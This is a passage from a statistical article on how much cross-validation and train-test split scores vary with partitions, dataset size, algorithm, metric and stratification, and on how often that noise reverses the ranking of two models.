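Even the measured spread is large enough to matter for the model's design. Adding a component that divides long answers into overlapping chunks raised the English score for recognising clear and unclear answers from 0.638 to 0.648, a gain of less than half the standard deviation of 0.024 across the three seeds.

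A standard deviation can also fail to reveal rare, very bad runs. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews from 3,000 training examples. In 50 runs, XLM-RoBERTa usually scored higher than BERT on a single random split, but it sometimes failed to learn and scored so much lower that its average fell slightly below BERT's. Each run used a newly drawn set of reviews, so the scores reflect more than internal variability. But such a failure would also affect ten-fold cross-validation. If one of the ten models scored 40 points below the others, the average would drop by four points, and whether that happened could depend on the partition or the random start of training.

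### Single splits and large benchmarks

Scores from a single train-test split vary much more than cross-validation scores, and many applied studies still rely on one split. Kodama, Ohnuma and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment from Routinely Collected Physical, Functional and Psychosocial Measures*, point out that a single split can favour one algorithm by chance. On one split of their data from 2,650 older adults in Japan, with 70% used for training, a random forest reached an AUROC of 0.722. This was 0.031 higher than LASSO, a regression that sets unhelpful coefficients to zero. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and the random forest's advantage over gradient-boosted trees was not significant (p = 0.059). The researchers also repeated the whole analysis on 100 random splits and concluded that machine learning added little over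 regression.

Scores also varied widely in another clinical study, *Comparison of Internal Validation Strategies for Estimating Machine Learning Model Performance*, which describes models that predict death within a year from liver cancer. The researchers first used one split with 80% of the patients for training, then added five more with new seeds, repeating the tuning each time. The AUROC of their random forest ranged from 0.731 to 0.892. For all three of their models, the original split gave a result towards the top of the range, better than on most of the other splits.

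The original split does not always give an unusually high score. *Classification of recurrence status after surgical treatment of chronic subdural hemorrhage* reports results for predicting whether bleeding around the brain returns after surgery, using 20 random splits of one dataset. The model's settings were fixed, so tuning did not add to the variation. The AUROC still ranged from 0.640 to 0.804, with a standard deviation of 0.041. The original result of 0.688 was close to the average of 0.707.

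Scores also vary between data splits in image classification. *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026) compares deep-learning methods for judging hazelnut quality over five splits. The balanced accuracy of the best method ranged from 83.8% to 88.9%, and the scores of the other leading methods varied more. No method came first on every split. The methods tended to do well or badly on the same splits, which suggests that much of the variation came from how difficult the test images were. Among the leading methods, the variation between splits was as large as the differences in their average scores.

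Benchmarks that cover many datasets can average out some of this noise. BeyondArena, a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data, uses up to 60 splits per dataset. In *Beyond IID* (2026), its developers tested how using fewer splits affects a model's win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that it wins. With a single split per dataset, the average win rates over the whole benchmark changed by well under 1%, so the overall ranking stayed almost the same. On several individual datasets, however, win rates shifted by more than 20%, which the developers describe as close to random noise, so a single split was not enough to show which model was best on a particular dataset.

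## What makes the spread large or small?

The accuracy of the random forest on 1,000 film reviews varied six times as much between partitions as the accuracy of the part-of-speech model on 10,000 words. The experiments differed in dataset size, learning algorithm and task, so comparing them cannot show which of the three was responsible. Simulations can separate these factors because researchers who generate the data can change one and hold the others fixed.

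### Dataset size

O'Connell and Speiser generated 6,000 datasets at each of three sizes (250, 500 and 1,000 observations) from one population, and drew 30 partitions of each dataset. Each observation had two inputs and a yes-or-no outcome, coded 1 or 0. They fitted their smoother, with the width of its neighbourhood fixed at every size, and scored it by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

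The table gives the variance of the Brier score over partitions, in millionths, with its share of the total variance in brackets.

| Folds | 250 observations | 500 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0 (15%) | 4.5 (8%) | 1.15 (4%) |
| 5 | 2.6 (2.5%) | 0.64 (1.3%) | 0.16 (0.6%) |
| 10 | 0.99 (1.0%) | 0.25 (0.5%) | 0.06 (0.2%) |

Doubling the data cuts internal variability to about a quarter, which matches the theoretical 1/n² rate. The sampling variance only halves, so the partition's share of the total variance also halves. With ten folds, increasing the data from 250 to 1,000 observations reduces the standard deviation over partitions from 0.0010 to 0.00025 and the total standard deviation from 0.010 to 0.005.

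The number of folds has an equally strong effect. At 250 observations, going from two folds to ten reduces internal variability by a factor of 18. Keeping two folds and collecting four times as much data reduces it by a factor of 16.

Many widely used datasets are at the small end of this range or below it. Eve and colleagues list ACI-Bench, a medical language benchmark with 207 samples; CUAD, a legal dataset with 510; and MBPP, a programming benchmark with 974. PubMedQA, which has been cited more than 2,500 times, has 1,000. Gaël Varoquaux, one of Eve's co-authors, had warned in 2018 that small samples leave cross-validation scores with large error bars.

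For a stable learner, most of that error bar comes from the draw of the data. If the leading terms of O'Connell and Speiser's formula still hold at 50 observations, ten-fold internal variability would be about 5% of the variance of the smoother's Brier score. In the film-review experiment, which had 1,000 observations and ten folds, the partition accounted for roughly 13% of the variance, compared with 0.2% for the smoother, a gap that dataset size cannot explain.

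### The learning algorithm

In O'Connell and Speiser's experiment with 25 observations, one-nearest-neighbour regression had 16 times the internal variance of the mean predictor on the same data, and so four times the standard deviation.

Averaging several neighbours instead of copying one reduces this effect. With q neighbours, there are about nq products of two noise terms, each with a weight of about 2/(nq), so the variance of their weighted sum is of order 4σ⁴/(nq). Using ten neighbours instead of one would reduce this variance about tenfold, but it would still fall only as 1/n as the dataset grows.

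Decision trees can also be unstable because every later split depends on the first. Two input variables may be almost equally good for that first split, so removing one fold rather than another can change which one the tree uses and alter many predictions. A random forest reduces this instability by averaging many trees.

Automatic tuning can also add instability. Eve and colleagues used random search to choose the settings of a small neural network on simulated data. Of 20,000 fits, 51 had a test error more than ten times the median. At that rate, about one ten-fold run in 40 would include at least one such fit, and a tenfold error in one fold nearly doubles the run's average error.

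Seed noise varies just as much between algorithms. In another simulation, Eve and colleagues fixed one train-test split with 100 training observations, trained each model on it 20 times with different random states, and repeated this on 1,000 datasets. They measured the gap between a model's score on the small test set and its score on 100,000 other observations, and calculated how much of the variance of that gap came from the random state alone:

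| Algorithm | Share from the random state |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression on 50 randomly generated features | 65% |
| Neural network with 32 hidden units | 55% |
| ExtraTrees (200 randomised trees) | 1% |
| Ridge regression on the original inputs | 0% |

The 200 trees are random too, but their randomness averages out within one fit. A network has no such averaging, so rerunning it on the same split can give a noticeably different score. In K-fold cross-validation, each of the K models starts from its own random state. Averaging the folds divides the variance from this source by K but does not cancel it exactly, whereas the effects of single observations do cancel because every observation has equal weight.

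The four language-processing tasks fit this account. To compare tasks of different sizes, suppose that some predictions are right in half the partitions, independently of one another, and the rest never change. If b predictions vary this way, the number of correct answers has a variance of b/4. The observed spreads correspond to b being 21% of the tweets, 12% of the film reviews, 9% of the news items and 3% of the words. The two highest percentages come from the neural network and the random forest, the two models with random training. This is weak evidence, because the tasks differ in other ways and real predictions tend to change together.

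Rodríguez Fernández, Pérez Martínez and Lozano Alonso (2009), in *A sensitivity study of bias and variance of k-fold cross-validation*, divided the variance of the score into sensitivity to changes in the training set and sensitivity to changes in the folds. These correspond to sampling variance and internal variability. They used artificial populations, for which they could compute the quantities exactly, and compared naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent within each class, with a nearest-neighbour classifier, at several sample sizes and with 2, 5, 10 and n folds. The journal version is *Sensitivity Analysis of k-Fold Cross Validation in Prediction Error Estimation* (2010).

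Rodríguez, Pérez and Lozano (2013), in *A general framework for the statistical analysis of the sources of variance*, extended the method to held-out sets and the bootstrap, with and without stratification, and tested naive Bayes and the decision-tree learner C4.5. They argue that estimating one classifier's error requires low bias and low variance, while choosing between classifiers mainly requires low variance, provided that the bias is the same for all of them. The researchers checked that condition in their experiments. It can fail when one classifier benefits much more than another from extra data, because training on only K−1 folds then raises its error more.

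### How badly K-fold cross-validation can do

Even a very simple algorithm can be highly unstable. The majority algorithm, for example, ignores the inputs and always predicts the more common label in its training data. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, so its true error rate is 50% whatever it predicts, and a researcher runs ten-fold cross-validation on 100 observations.

If 56 or more observations have the same label, every training set has the same majority, so all partitions give the same score and internal variability is zero. If the labels split 50 to 50, a fold that happens to contain more ones leaves more zeros for training, so the model predicts zero and gets most of the fold wrong. The reverse happens for a fold with more zeros. The error rate averages about 62% over partitions, with a standard deviation of about three points. The same algorithm can thus have no internal variability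 on one dataset and a good deal on another from the same population. Kohavi's iris example also has the flaw that holding out more of one class makes the model predict a different one.

*The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2025) derives an exact formula for the covariance between two fold scores of the majority algorithm. For 100 observations, the formula gives the following typical distances (root mean squared error) between the cross-validation score and the true value of 50%.

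| Folds | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 100 (leave-one-out) | 15.0 |
| A fixed prediction scored on all 100 observations | 5.0 |

Leave-one-out does worst even though it has no internal variability, meaning its score never changes when the data are reshuffled. In about 8% of datasets the labels split 50-50, and leave-one-out then gets every prediction wrong. Its estimated error rate in those datasets is 100%, which is far from the truth.

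The result extends to every algorithm that minimises the error on its training data. Consider a population in which all observations have the same input and the labels are coin flips. Such an algorithm minimises its training error by predicting the majority label, so it behaves like the majority algorithm. Nachum and colleagues conclude that the cross-validation estimate of its error has a worst-case mean squared error of at least order √K/n. When a fixed prediction is scored on n new observations, the estimate of its error has a mean squared error of at most 1/(4n). In the worst case, cross-validation therefore cannot use all n observations as efficiently as an independent test set of that size.

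This is consistent with the finding that the leading variance is the same for every K, which requires the effects of single observations to dominate. With coin-flip labels those effects are practically zero, because the expected error on any observation is about one half whatever its label. Nearly all the variance therefore comes from joint effects. If 60% of the population had one label, a large sample would almost never be close to a tie, and the majority algorithm would be very stable.

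Some algorithms do still worse. For each K of three or more, Nachum and colleagues constructed one for which the error of the cross-validation estimate is of order K/n, the same rate as for a single held-out fold. The algorithm predicts all zeros or all ones, and switches whenever the number of ones in the training data passes another multiple of √m, where m is the fold size. With large folds, the covariance between two fold scores stays near 0.042/m however many folds there are, while the variance of a single fold's score is 0.25/m. Averaging more folds of that size therefore never reduces the variance below about a sixth of the single fold's. The algorithm is impractical, but its existence rules out any general guarantee of a better rate.

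Their other example favours many folds, whereas the majority algorithm favours few. An algorithm has to recover a linear rule with 95 unknown coefficients, in arithmetic modulo a prime number, from 100 noise-free observations. It picks at random among the rules that fit its training data perfectly. Trained on all 100 observations, it almost certainly finds the right rule. The ten-fold models have only 90 observations each, too few to determine 95 coefficients, and almost always pick a wrong one. With a large prime, ten-fold cross-validation then gives an error rate near 100% for a model that makes no errors. Leave-one-out avoids this because it trains each model on 99 observations.

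These bounds concern the total error against the true loss of the model trained on all the data, and internal variability is only one part of that error. They describe the worst population for each algorithm, so they are of little use for judging a typical dataset.

### Why AUC behaves differently

The spread also depends on the metric. O'Connell and Speiser scored the same kind of smoother on populations with the same inputs, using squared error for a continuous outcome and the Brier score and AUC for a yes-or-no outcome. The table gives the partition's share of the total variance at 250 observations.

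| Folds | Squared error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 15% | 11% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.2% |

Internal variability falls as the number of folds increases for squared error and the Brier score. For AUC, it is lowest at five folds and higher at ten.

AUC, called AUROC in the health studies above, is computed from pairs of one case (a positive observation) and one control (a negative one). The usual procedure computes the AUC within each fold and averages the results, because each fold's scores come from a different model and may not be on the same scale. It therefore never compares a case with a control in another fold.

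When AUC is calculated within each fold and then averaged, it compares only cases and controls in the same fold. With 100 cases and 100 controls, there are 10,000 possible pairs. Ten stratified folds contain 10 cases and 10 controls each, so each fold supplies 100 pairs and the whole run covers 1,000. Another partition compares a different tenth of the pairs. With two folds, each partition covers half of them. Accuracy and the Brier score avoid this problem because they score observations individually, and every partition tests every observation.

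For n₁ cases and n₀ controls, the incomplete coverage adds a variance of

(K − 1) × ς² / (n₁ × n₀),

where ς² measures how much a comparison depends on the particular pair, beyond how highly the case and the control usually rank. In the simulation ς² was about 0.06. With about 105 cases and 145 controls, the formula gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ for ten folds, which is most of the measured internal variability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁵. For two folds it gives only 0.4 × 10⁻⁵ out of 9.0 × 10⁻⁵. There the main source is the way observations train models for one another, and that effect shrinks as K grows.

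Rare outcomes make the coverage problem worse because they leave fewer pairs. In a study of 200 people with ten folds, this term has a standard deviation of 0.007 if half of them are cases and 0.012 if only 20 are, assuming ς² is 0.06 in both. But more folds give larger training sets, so an intermediate number of folds can be best for AUC. In the simulation, five-fold cross-validation had lower total variance than ten-fold at all three dataset sizes.

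Yousef's paired K-fold cross-validation removes the coverage problem. It divides the cases and the controls separately into K folds, and trains one model for every combination of a left-out case fold and a left-out control fold. Each case-control pair then gets exactly one comparison. This requires K² model fits, or 100 for K = 10. Leave-pair-out, which leaves out one case and one control at a time, has no internal variability, but it would take 3,600 fits in the study with 20 cases.

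### What stratification changes

Stratification prevents the most obvious failure with rare outcomes, which is a fold that contains no cases and so has an undefined AUC. If a researcher randomly assigns 20 cases and 180 controls to ten equal folds, a given fold has about an 11% chance of containing no cases.

When the classes are balanced, the benefit of stratification depends on the model. Eve and colleagues tested this on PatchCamelyon, a collection of small images from scans of lymph nodes. About half the images show cancer that has spread. They fine-tuned three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Each split used 400 images for training and tuning and 100 for testing. They repeated the experiment on 100 samples of images, using both random and stratified splits. To isolate the noise of testing, they subtracted each model's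 score on 244,912 other images.

The table shows how many times larger the variance was without stratification. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Metric | Convolutional networks, one split | Transformer, one split | Transformer, average of 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 to 1.02 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Brier score | 0.75 to 0.95 | 35 | 14 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.83 to 1.06 | 48 | 22 |

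Stratification made no detectable difference for the convolutional networks, where every confidence interval for the variance reduction factor included 1. For the transformer, it halved the variance of accuracy and reduced the variance of the two probability-based metrics far more. The exact factors are uncertain, and the interval for the Brier score runs from 11.5 to 137.

The transformer had mostly failed to learn. Its accuracy averaged 58%, and about half of its fits stayed below 60%. When a model gives nearly every image the same prediction, its score depends on the class proportions of the test set. If it gives each image a 70% probability of showing cancer, the squared error is 0.09 for an image with cancer and 0.49 for one without. Its Brier score is then 0.29 on a test set with 50 images of each class, and 0.27 on one with 55 cancer images and 45 others. Shifts of this size are common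 in random test sets of 100 images, where the share of each class has a standard deviation of five percentage points. Stratification removes these shifts. If a model makes similar errors on both classes, its score barely depends on the class proportions, even without stratification.

The experiment used single random train-test splits, so its reduction by a factor of 35 does not imply an equal reduction for K-fold cross-validation, which already limits this problem by testing every image once. A model that gives every image the same prediction in every round has the same K-fold score under all partitions. If the model instead predicts the share of cancer images in the training data, the formula for the mean predictor applies. Exact stratification then gives every fold the same mean and removes internal variability completely, but that variability is already small. With 500 images and ten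 folds, the standard deviation without stratification would be about 0.0005, on a Brier score of about 0.25.

Eve and colleagues recommend stratifying in every classification task because it takes almost no extra work and did not detectably raise the variance in any of their runs.

### Folds that differ in their inputs

Folds with equal class proportions can still differ in their inputs. If one fold happens to contain most of the patients over 80, the model tested on that fold has trained mainly on younger people. Statisticians call this difference in inputs between training and test data covariate shift.

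In small datasets, chance alone produces sizeable differences between the test fold and the training data. With 100 observations and ten folds, an input's mean in the test fold typically differs from its mean in the training data by a third of a standard deviation. With 20 unrelated inputs, the largest difference is typically about 0.7 standard deviations. With 10,000 observations and the same number of inputs and folds, the largest difference is about 0.07 standard deviations.

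*A Study on the Impact of Partition-Induced Dataset Shift* (Moreno-Torres, Sáez and Herrera, 2012) compared four ways of forming folds by measuring the AUC of several classifiers and counting how many repetitions each needed before its score settled. The methods that produced more covariate shift could make a single score less accurate and required more repetitions to reach a stable one. This agrees with the theory that a partition affects the score mainly through which observations share a fold. Spreading similar observations over different folds makes the partitions more alike.

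### Grouped data

Spreading similar observations over different folds is a mistake if they come from the same person. A model can learn to recognise an individual, and if that person's records are in both the training and test data, the score will overestimate how well the model predicts new people. Researchers such as Alve therefore assign whole participants to folds. Shuffling then reassigns participants instead of records, and there may be far fewer participants than records.

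The mean predictor shows how much grouping can matter. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records, 20 from each of 50 people, and two records from the same person have a correlation of 0.3. Keeping each person's records together multiplies the variance of a fold mean by 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The partition term in the score depends on the squared deviations of the fold means, so its standard deviation also grows by a factor of 6.7. With ten folds and σ = 1, it rises from 0.001 to about 0.007. The sampling standard deviation rises only from 0.045 to 0.074 if the data are normal. Grouping therefore raises the partition's share of the variance from about 0.05% to 0.8%, which is still small for such a stable model.

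For an unstable learner, the number of people matters more than these percentages suggest, because each fold removes whole individuals from training. With 50 participants and ten folds, each model is trained without five people, and the shuffle determines which five. O'Connell and Speiser leave dependent data to future research, but their theory can still apply if each person, with all of their records, counts as one observation and the score weights every person equally. The sample size n is then 50 people rather than 1,000 records.

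## When does the noise hide a real difference between two models?

Cross-validation ranks two models reliably only when the true difference between them is large compared with the standard deviation of the estimated difference. A spread of 0.7 points in a model's score can easily hide its advantage over a rival that is half a point worse, but is unlikely to hide its advantage over one that is five points worse. According to *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025), finding the better model requires that the variability of the estimates not obscure the true differences.

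Suppose the estimated difference between two models is roughly normal, with mean equal to the true difference δ and standard deviation s. The worse model then appears better with probability Φ(−δ/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 31% when δ is half of s, 16% when δ equals s, and 2% when δ is twice s.

For now, the true difference between two models means the gap between their scores after averaging over every partition of one dataset. The value of s depends heavily on whether the models share partitions. Suppose the dataset is the numbers 1 to 6, split into two folds. Model A predicts the mean of its training data, and model B predicts that mean plus 0.5. Over a complete K-fold run with equal folds, A's prediction errors sum to zero, so adding 0.5 to every prediction raises the average squared error by exactly 0.25, whatever the partition.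 A researcher who scores both models on the same partition therefore always ranks them correctly. If each model gets its own random partition, B has the lower loss in 38 of the 100 equally likely combinations.

### The variance of a difference

Let A and B now stand for the two scores, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ over partitions and correlation ρ. The deviation of A − B from its mean is the deviation of A minus the deviation of B. Squaring this and taking the average gives

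variance of (A − B) = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

If both models' scores have standard deviation σ and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Separate random partitions of one dataset make the two scores independent, so ρ is zero and the difference has a standard deviation of 1.41σ. Shared partitions usually make ρ positive, because a partition that is unlucky for one model tends to be unlucky for the other. When ρ is above 0.5, the difference varies less than either score.

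In the film-review experiment, Moss and colleagues found that the tuned random forest's score had a standard deviation of 0.700 points with one run of five-fold cross-validation and 0.233 points with ten repetitions. The table gives the odds that the worse of two models comes out ahead, assuming that both have these spreads, that the true difference between them is 0.5 points, and that their scores have a correlation of 0.8 on shared partitions.

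| Comparison | Standard deviation of the difference (points) | Gap divided by standard deviation | Worse model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run each, separate partitions | 0.99 | 0.51 | 31% |
| One run each, shared partitions | 0.44 | 1.13 | 13% |
| Ten runs each, separate partitions | 0.33 | 1.52 | 6.5% |
| Ten runs each, shared partitions | 0.15 | 3.39 | 0.03% |

Using the same fold assignments for both models removes more than half of the errors and takes no extra computing. Repeating the cross-validation ten times removes more, but takes ten times as much computing.

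### How strongly do two models' scores correlate?

The benefit of testing two models on the same split depends on how correlated their scores are, which varies from one pair of models to another. *Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables* (2026) compares several neural networks on the same 30 random train-test splits, using R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. The networks' scores had pairwise correlations of about 0.93 to 0.95. Each network's R² had a standard deviation of about 0.0074 across the splits, while the differences between networks had standard deviations of 0.0024 to 0.0029. Two of the networks differed by 0.0032 on average. Under a normal approximation, the chance of ranking these two wrongly is about 11% on a single shared split and about 38% with a separate split for each network.

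Correlations can also be much lower. scikit-learn's *Statistical comparison of models using grid search* compares four versions of a classifier, each with a different kernel, the function that measures how similar two observations are. In the results shown in the Spanish translation hosted by qu4nt, the radial version's scores across test folds had a correlation of 0.88 with the linear version's, 0.78 with the cubic version's and 0.35 with the quadratic version's. For the half-point gap in the table, these correlations would give error rates of 7%, 14% and 27%.

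Both sets of correlations come from single test sets, where a hard test set lowers every model's score. In a complete K-fold run, this effect largely cancels even if the models don't share partitions, and the remaining noise may be more or less correlated between two models than their scores on single test sets are. The 0.8 in the table is therefore an assumption. It is plausible for similar models, and researchers can check it for their own pair by running both models on a few dozen shared partitions.

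Seed noise limits how much sharing a partition can help, because a network's random starting weights do not depend on the partition. If half the variance of each score comes from independent seeds, the correlation between the scores cannot exceed 0.5, and the error rate for the half-point gap cannot fall below 24%. The 0.700 points that Moss and colleagues measured include the forest's own randomness, so a correlation of 0.8 may be too high for two random forests.

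Sharing also helps little if only one model is unstable. With standard deviations of 0.70 and 0.10 points and a correlation of 0.8, it reduces the error rate from 24% to 21%, because the stable model has too little noise to cancel much of the other's.

### The ranking on another dataset

These odds all describe the chance that a random partition of one dataset reverses the order given by the average over all partitions. That average could itself rank the models wrongly, because a different sample from the same population would give a different gap. O'Connell and Speiser's two-part variance formula also applies here, with the difference between the two models' losses on each observation as the loss. The total variance of the difference is therefore its sampling variance plus its variance over partitions.

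For classifiers, the sampling part depends mainly on how often the two models disagree. Suppose only one model is right on 10% of film reviews, the better model on 5.25% and the worse one on 4.75%, so the gap is again 0.5 points. Each review adds 1, −1 or 0 to the difference in correct answers, with a variance of about 0.10. For 1,000 independent reviews, the standard deviation of the difference in accuracy is √(0.10/1,000), or 1.0 point. This calculation leaves out the effect of training on different reviews.

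Adding sampling noise to partition noise raises the chance that the worse model wins from 31% to 36% when each model is run once on a separate partition, and from 13% to 32% when the models share a partition. Averaging over every possible partition would still leave the chance at 31%. Partition noise hides the models' ranking on these 1,000 reviews, but sampling noise is the main reason their ranking in the population is hidden. Under the same assumptions, reducing the chance that the worse model wins to 5% would take about 11,000 reviews, even with no partition noise.

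Scoring both models on the same data removes much of the sampling noise, whether or not they share partitions. If two models with 72% accuracy were scored on separate samples of 1,000 reviews, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, instead of 1.0 on a shared sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which deals with testing language models on sets of questions, calls the effect of comparing two models question by question a "free" reduction in variance. The reduction depends on the models tending to do well on the same questions. If their scores on each question are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference on a question is 1/12, half of what it would be for independent scores.

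Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, demonstrates this cancellation with 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,600 observations and ten inputs. Wager fitted gradient-boosted trees and a regression forest to each dataset, and the forest was noticeably more accurate on new data. The cross-validated errors of the two methods had almost the same distribution across datasets, so the separate scores seemed not to show which method was better. But the difference between the two scores on each dataset consistently favoured the forest. Wager used ten-fold cross-validation for boosting and out-of-bag scoring for the forest, which tests each observation on the trees that did not train on it. The methods therefore had no partition in common, so the noise that cancelled came from the shared dataset.

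Wager's explanation divides the cross-validated squared error of a model into three parts:

1. The average squared error of the best possible predictor on these observations. It is the same for every model, and its random error shrinks as n^(−0.5).
2. The model's excess error, which is its average squared distance from the best possible predictor. It shrinks as n^(−2γ), where γ is between 0.25 and 0.5 for the flexible methods Wager considers.
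3. A cross-term between the noise in the outcomes and the model's mistakes, which averages zero and shrinks at least as fast as n^(−0.5−γ).

The first part of the noise dominates a single model's score but cancels in the difference between two models. If γ = 0.4, ten times as much data shrinks the gap in excess error by a factor of 6.3, but shrinks the noise in a single score by a factor of only 3.2. More data would therefore make the models harder to rank if each had its own dataset. On a shared dataset, only the cross-term remains, and it shrinks by a factor of 7.9, so the ranking slowly becomes more reliable. The proof requires one model to learn at a faster rate than the other, or at the same rate with a clearly smaller error.

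Two nearly identical models may not satisfy that requirement. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, studied two LASSO regressions with slightly different penalties. They considered the ratio of two quantities: how much replacing one training observation affects the loss, and how much the loss varies between test observations. For a single LASSO, this ratio multiplied by n goes to zero as the dataset grows. For the difference between the two regressions, the same product grows at least as fast as √n, because the variation between test observations cancels almost completely while the effects of training cancel less completely. The theorem mainly concerns the validity of confidence intervals, but it also suggests that in such close comparisons the partition may still contribute a sizeable part of the noise even with a lot of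 data.

### When the better average loses most of the time

Under the normal approximation, the worse model never has more than a 50% chance of winning. But a model that occasionally fails badly can win more than half the time and still be worse on average. In Eve and colleagues' comparison of BERT and XLM-RoBERTa on 3,000 Yelp reviews, for example, XLM-RoBERTa usually won but sometimes failed to learn.

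Each of the 50 runs used its own sample of reviews and scored both models on the same 20 random train-test splits. To find the true ranking, the researchers also scored all 1,000 fitted versions of each model on 600,000 other reviews. BERT's average accuracy on these was 0.56 points higher. On a single split, however, XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in roughly 70% to 85% of runs, depending on the size of the test set.

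The single split gave the same ranking as the averages in 24% of runs, and adding test data reduced this to 18% or less. More test data makes the measurement of each fitted model more precise, but it cannot reveal a failure that did not happen on that split. Averaging five splits gave the same ranking as the averages in 30% of runs, and averaging twenty did so in 56%.

An invented example shows why progress is so slow. Suppose XLM-RoBERTa beats BERT by 1.5 points when training succeeds, but fails in 5% of fits and then scores 40 points lower than BERT. It wins on 95% of single splits, yet its average is 0.575 points below BERT's. One failure in 20 splits is enough to put BERT ahead on average, and the chance of at least one is 64%. In a single ten-fold run that chance is 40%, so two such runs on the same data would disagree about the better model almost half the time. The normal approximation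 would put the chance that XLM-RoBERTa wins a single split at 47%, about half the actual figure.

The experiment had only 50 runs, so the 56% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction, and the gap of 0.56 points has a standard error of 0.26. With 1,000 training reviews, BERT's lead was 2.9 points. The ranking from a single split then matched the ranking of the averages in 68% of runs, and the ranking from twenty splits matched it in 78%, a difference that could be due to chance.

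### Which ranking does the user want?

Both answers about BERT and XLM-RoBERTa are defensible, because one ranks the models by average score and the other by how often they win. The average is the better guide for someone who will train the model many times without checking the results, because failed runs won't be caught and discarded. The average is also what a K-fold score estimates.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, prefer to compare models by the probability that A outperforms B. They define this as the share of paired runs, with different data splits and random starts, in which A scores higher. They recommend calling A better only if the result is statistically significant and this probability could plausibly reach 75%. XLM-RoBERTa would come close to that threshold or pass it, despite its lower average.

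The better model's probability of winning also depends on how the researcher sets up the comparison. In the example with the half-point gap, the better model wins 69% of single runs when the two models use separate partitions and 87% when they share them. A threshold of 75% is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states what varied between runs.

Someone who needs one working model wants to know how that model performs, rather than how its learning algorithm performs on average. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024) applies this distinction between an algorithm and the particular model it produced to comparisons. A user who trains XLM-RoBERTa once and checks it on some held-out reviews would notice a 40-point failure and could train it again. Eve and colleagues treat any such selection as part of the learning algorithm, as long as it uses only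 training data. XLM-RoBERTa with automatic restarts is then a new algorithm with its own average, which in the invented example would be about 1.5 points above BERT's.

The ranking can also change with the amount of training data. In the same study's experiments on images of lymph-node tissue, DenseNet121 was more accurate than MobileNetV2 with 24 or 80 training images, but less accurate with 240 or 400. Two-fold cross-validation trains each model on half the data, so on a dataset near the size where the ranking switches, it could correctly favour DenseNet121 at half the data even though MobileNetV2 is better when trained on all of it. Removing the noise would not correct this bias.

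Finally, a developer may care more about which algorithm will do best on a new dataset than about results on any existing one. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) proposes ranking algorithms by their probability of winning on a future dataset, estimated from their ranks on existing benchmarks. Internal variability can still change an algorithm's rank on each benchmark, but using many datasets averages out part of that noise.

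### When the noise does no harm

Noise is unlikely to reverse the ranking of two models when the gap between their scores is large. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.70 points, the chance of a wrong ranking falls to 1% at a gap of 2.3 points on separate partitions, or 1.0 point on shared partitions with a correlation of 0.8. For the part-of-speech task, where the standard deviation was 0.092 points, a gap of 0.3 points is enough even on separate partitions. In the comparison of neural networks by R², the networks outperformed the simpler regression models by 0.022 to 0.029, many times the spread of the differences among the networks.

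Published improvements are often smaller than this. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the average improvement on a public list of benchmark results was about twice the standard deviation of a single result in their own experiments, which varied the data, the random starts and the tuning. If the noise in the two results is independent, the worse model has an 8% chance of winning a single comparison when the true gap is that size, and a 24% chance when the gap is half as large. The true gaps are probably smaller than the published ones, because authors are more likely to publish a comparison in which noise has helped their model.

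The tissue-image experiments show the combined effect of the gap and the amount of data. The table gives the share of 50 runs that ranked two networks correctly by accuracy. Each run drew new images and used random splits, so these figures also include sampling noise.

| Training images | Better and worse network | True gap (points) | One split | Average of 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | DenseNet121, WideResNet101 | 4.4 | 44% | 74% |
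| 80 | DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 | 0.8 | 56% | 60% |
| 240 | MobileNetV2, DenseNet121 | 0.9 | 46% | 82% |
| 400 | MobileNetV2, DenseNet121 | 0.3 | 46% | 70% |
| 640 | MobileNetV2, WideResNet101 | 4.0 | 74% | 100% |
| 640 | MobileNetV2, DenseNet121 | 0.06 | 46% | 54% |

A gap of about four points was easy to find with 640 training images but hard to find with 24. In the smaller case, each test set contained only six images, and ties, which count as failures, were common. Over 20 splits, a gap of about 0.9 points was also found far more often with 240 training images than with 80.

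A large dataset can also make the choice of partition harmless if both learners are stable. The standard deviation due to the partition would then fall from 0.70 points at 1,000 reviews to 0.07 at 10,000, and the partition would almost never reverse a half-point gap, even if each model had its own. If the internal variance fell only as fast as the sampling variance, the standard deviation at 10,000 reviews would be 0.22 points, and with separate partitions the worse model would still win about 5.5% of the time.

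The noise also does little harm when the models are nearly equal, because choosing the worse one then loses almost no performance. The expected loss in performance from choosing by a noisy score is the gap between the models multiplied by the chance of choosing the worse one. The table gives this loss when each model is run once on its own partition, where the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.99 points.

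| True gap (points) | Worse model wins | Expected loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 22% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.004 |

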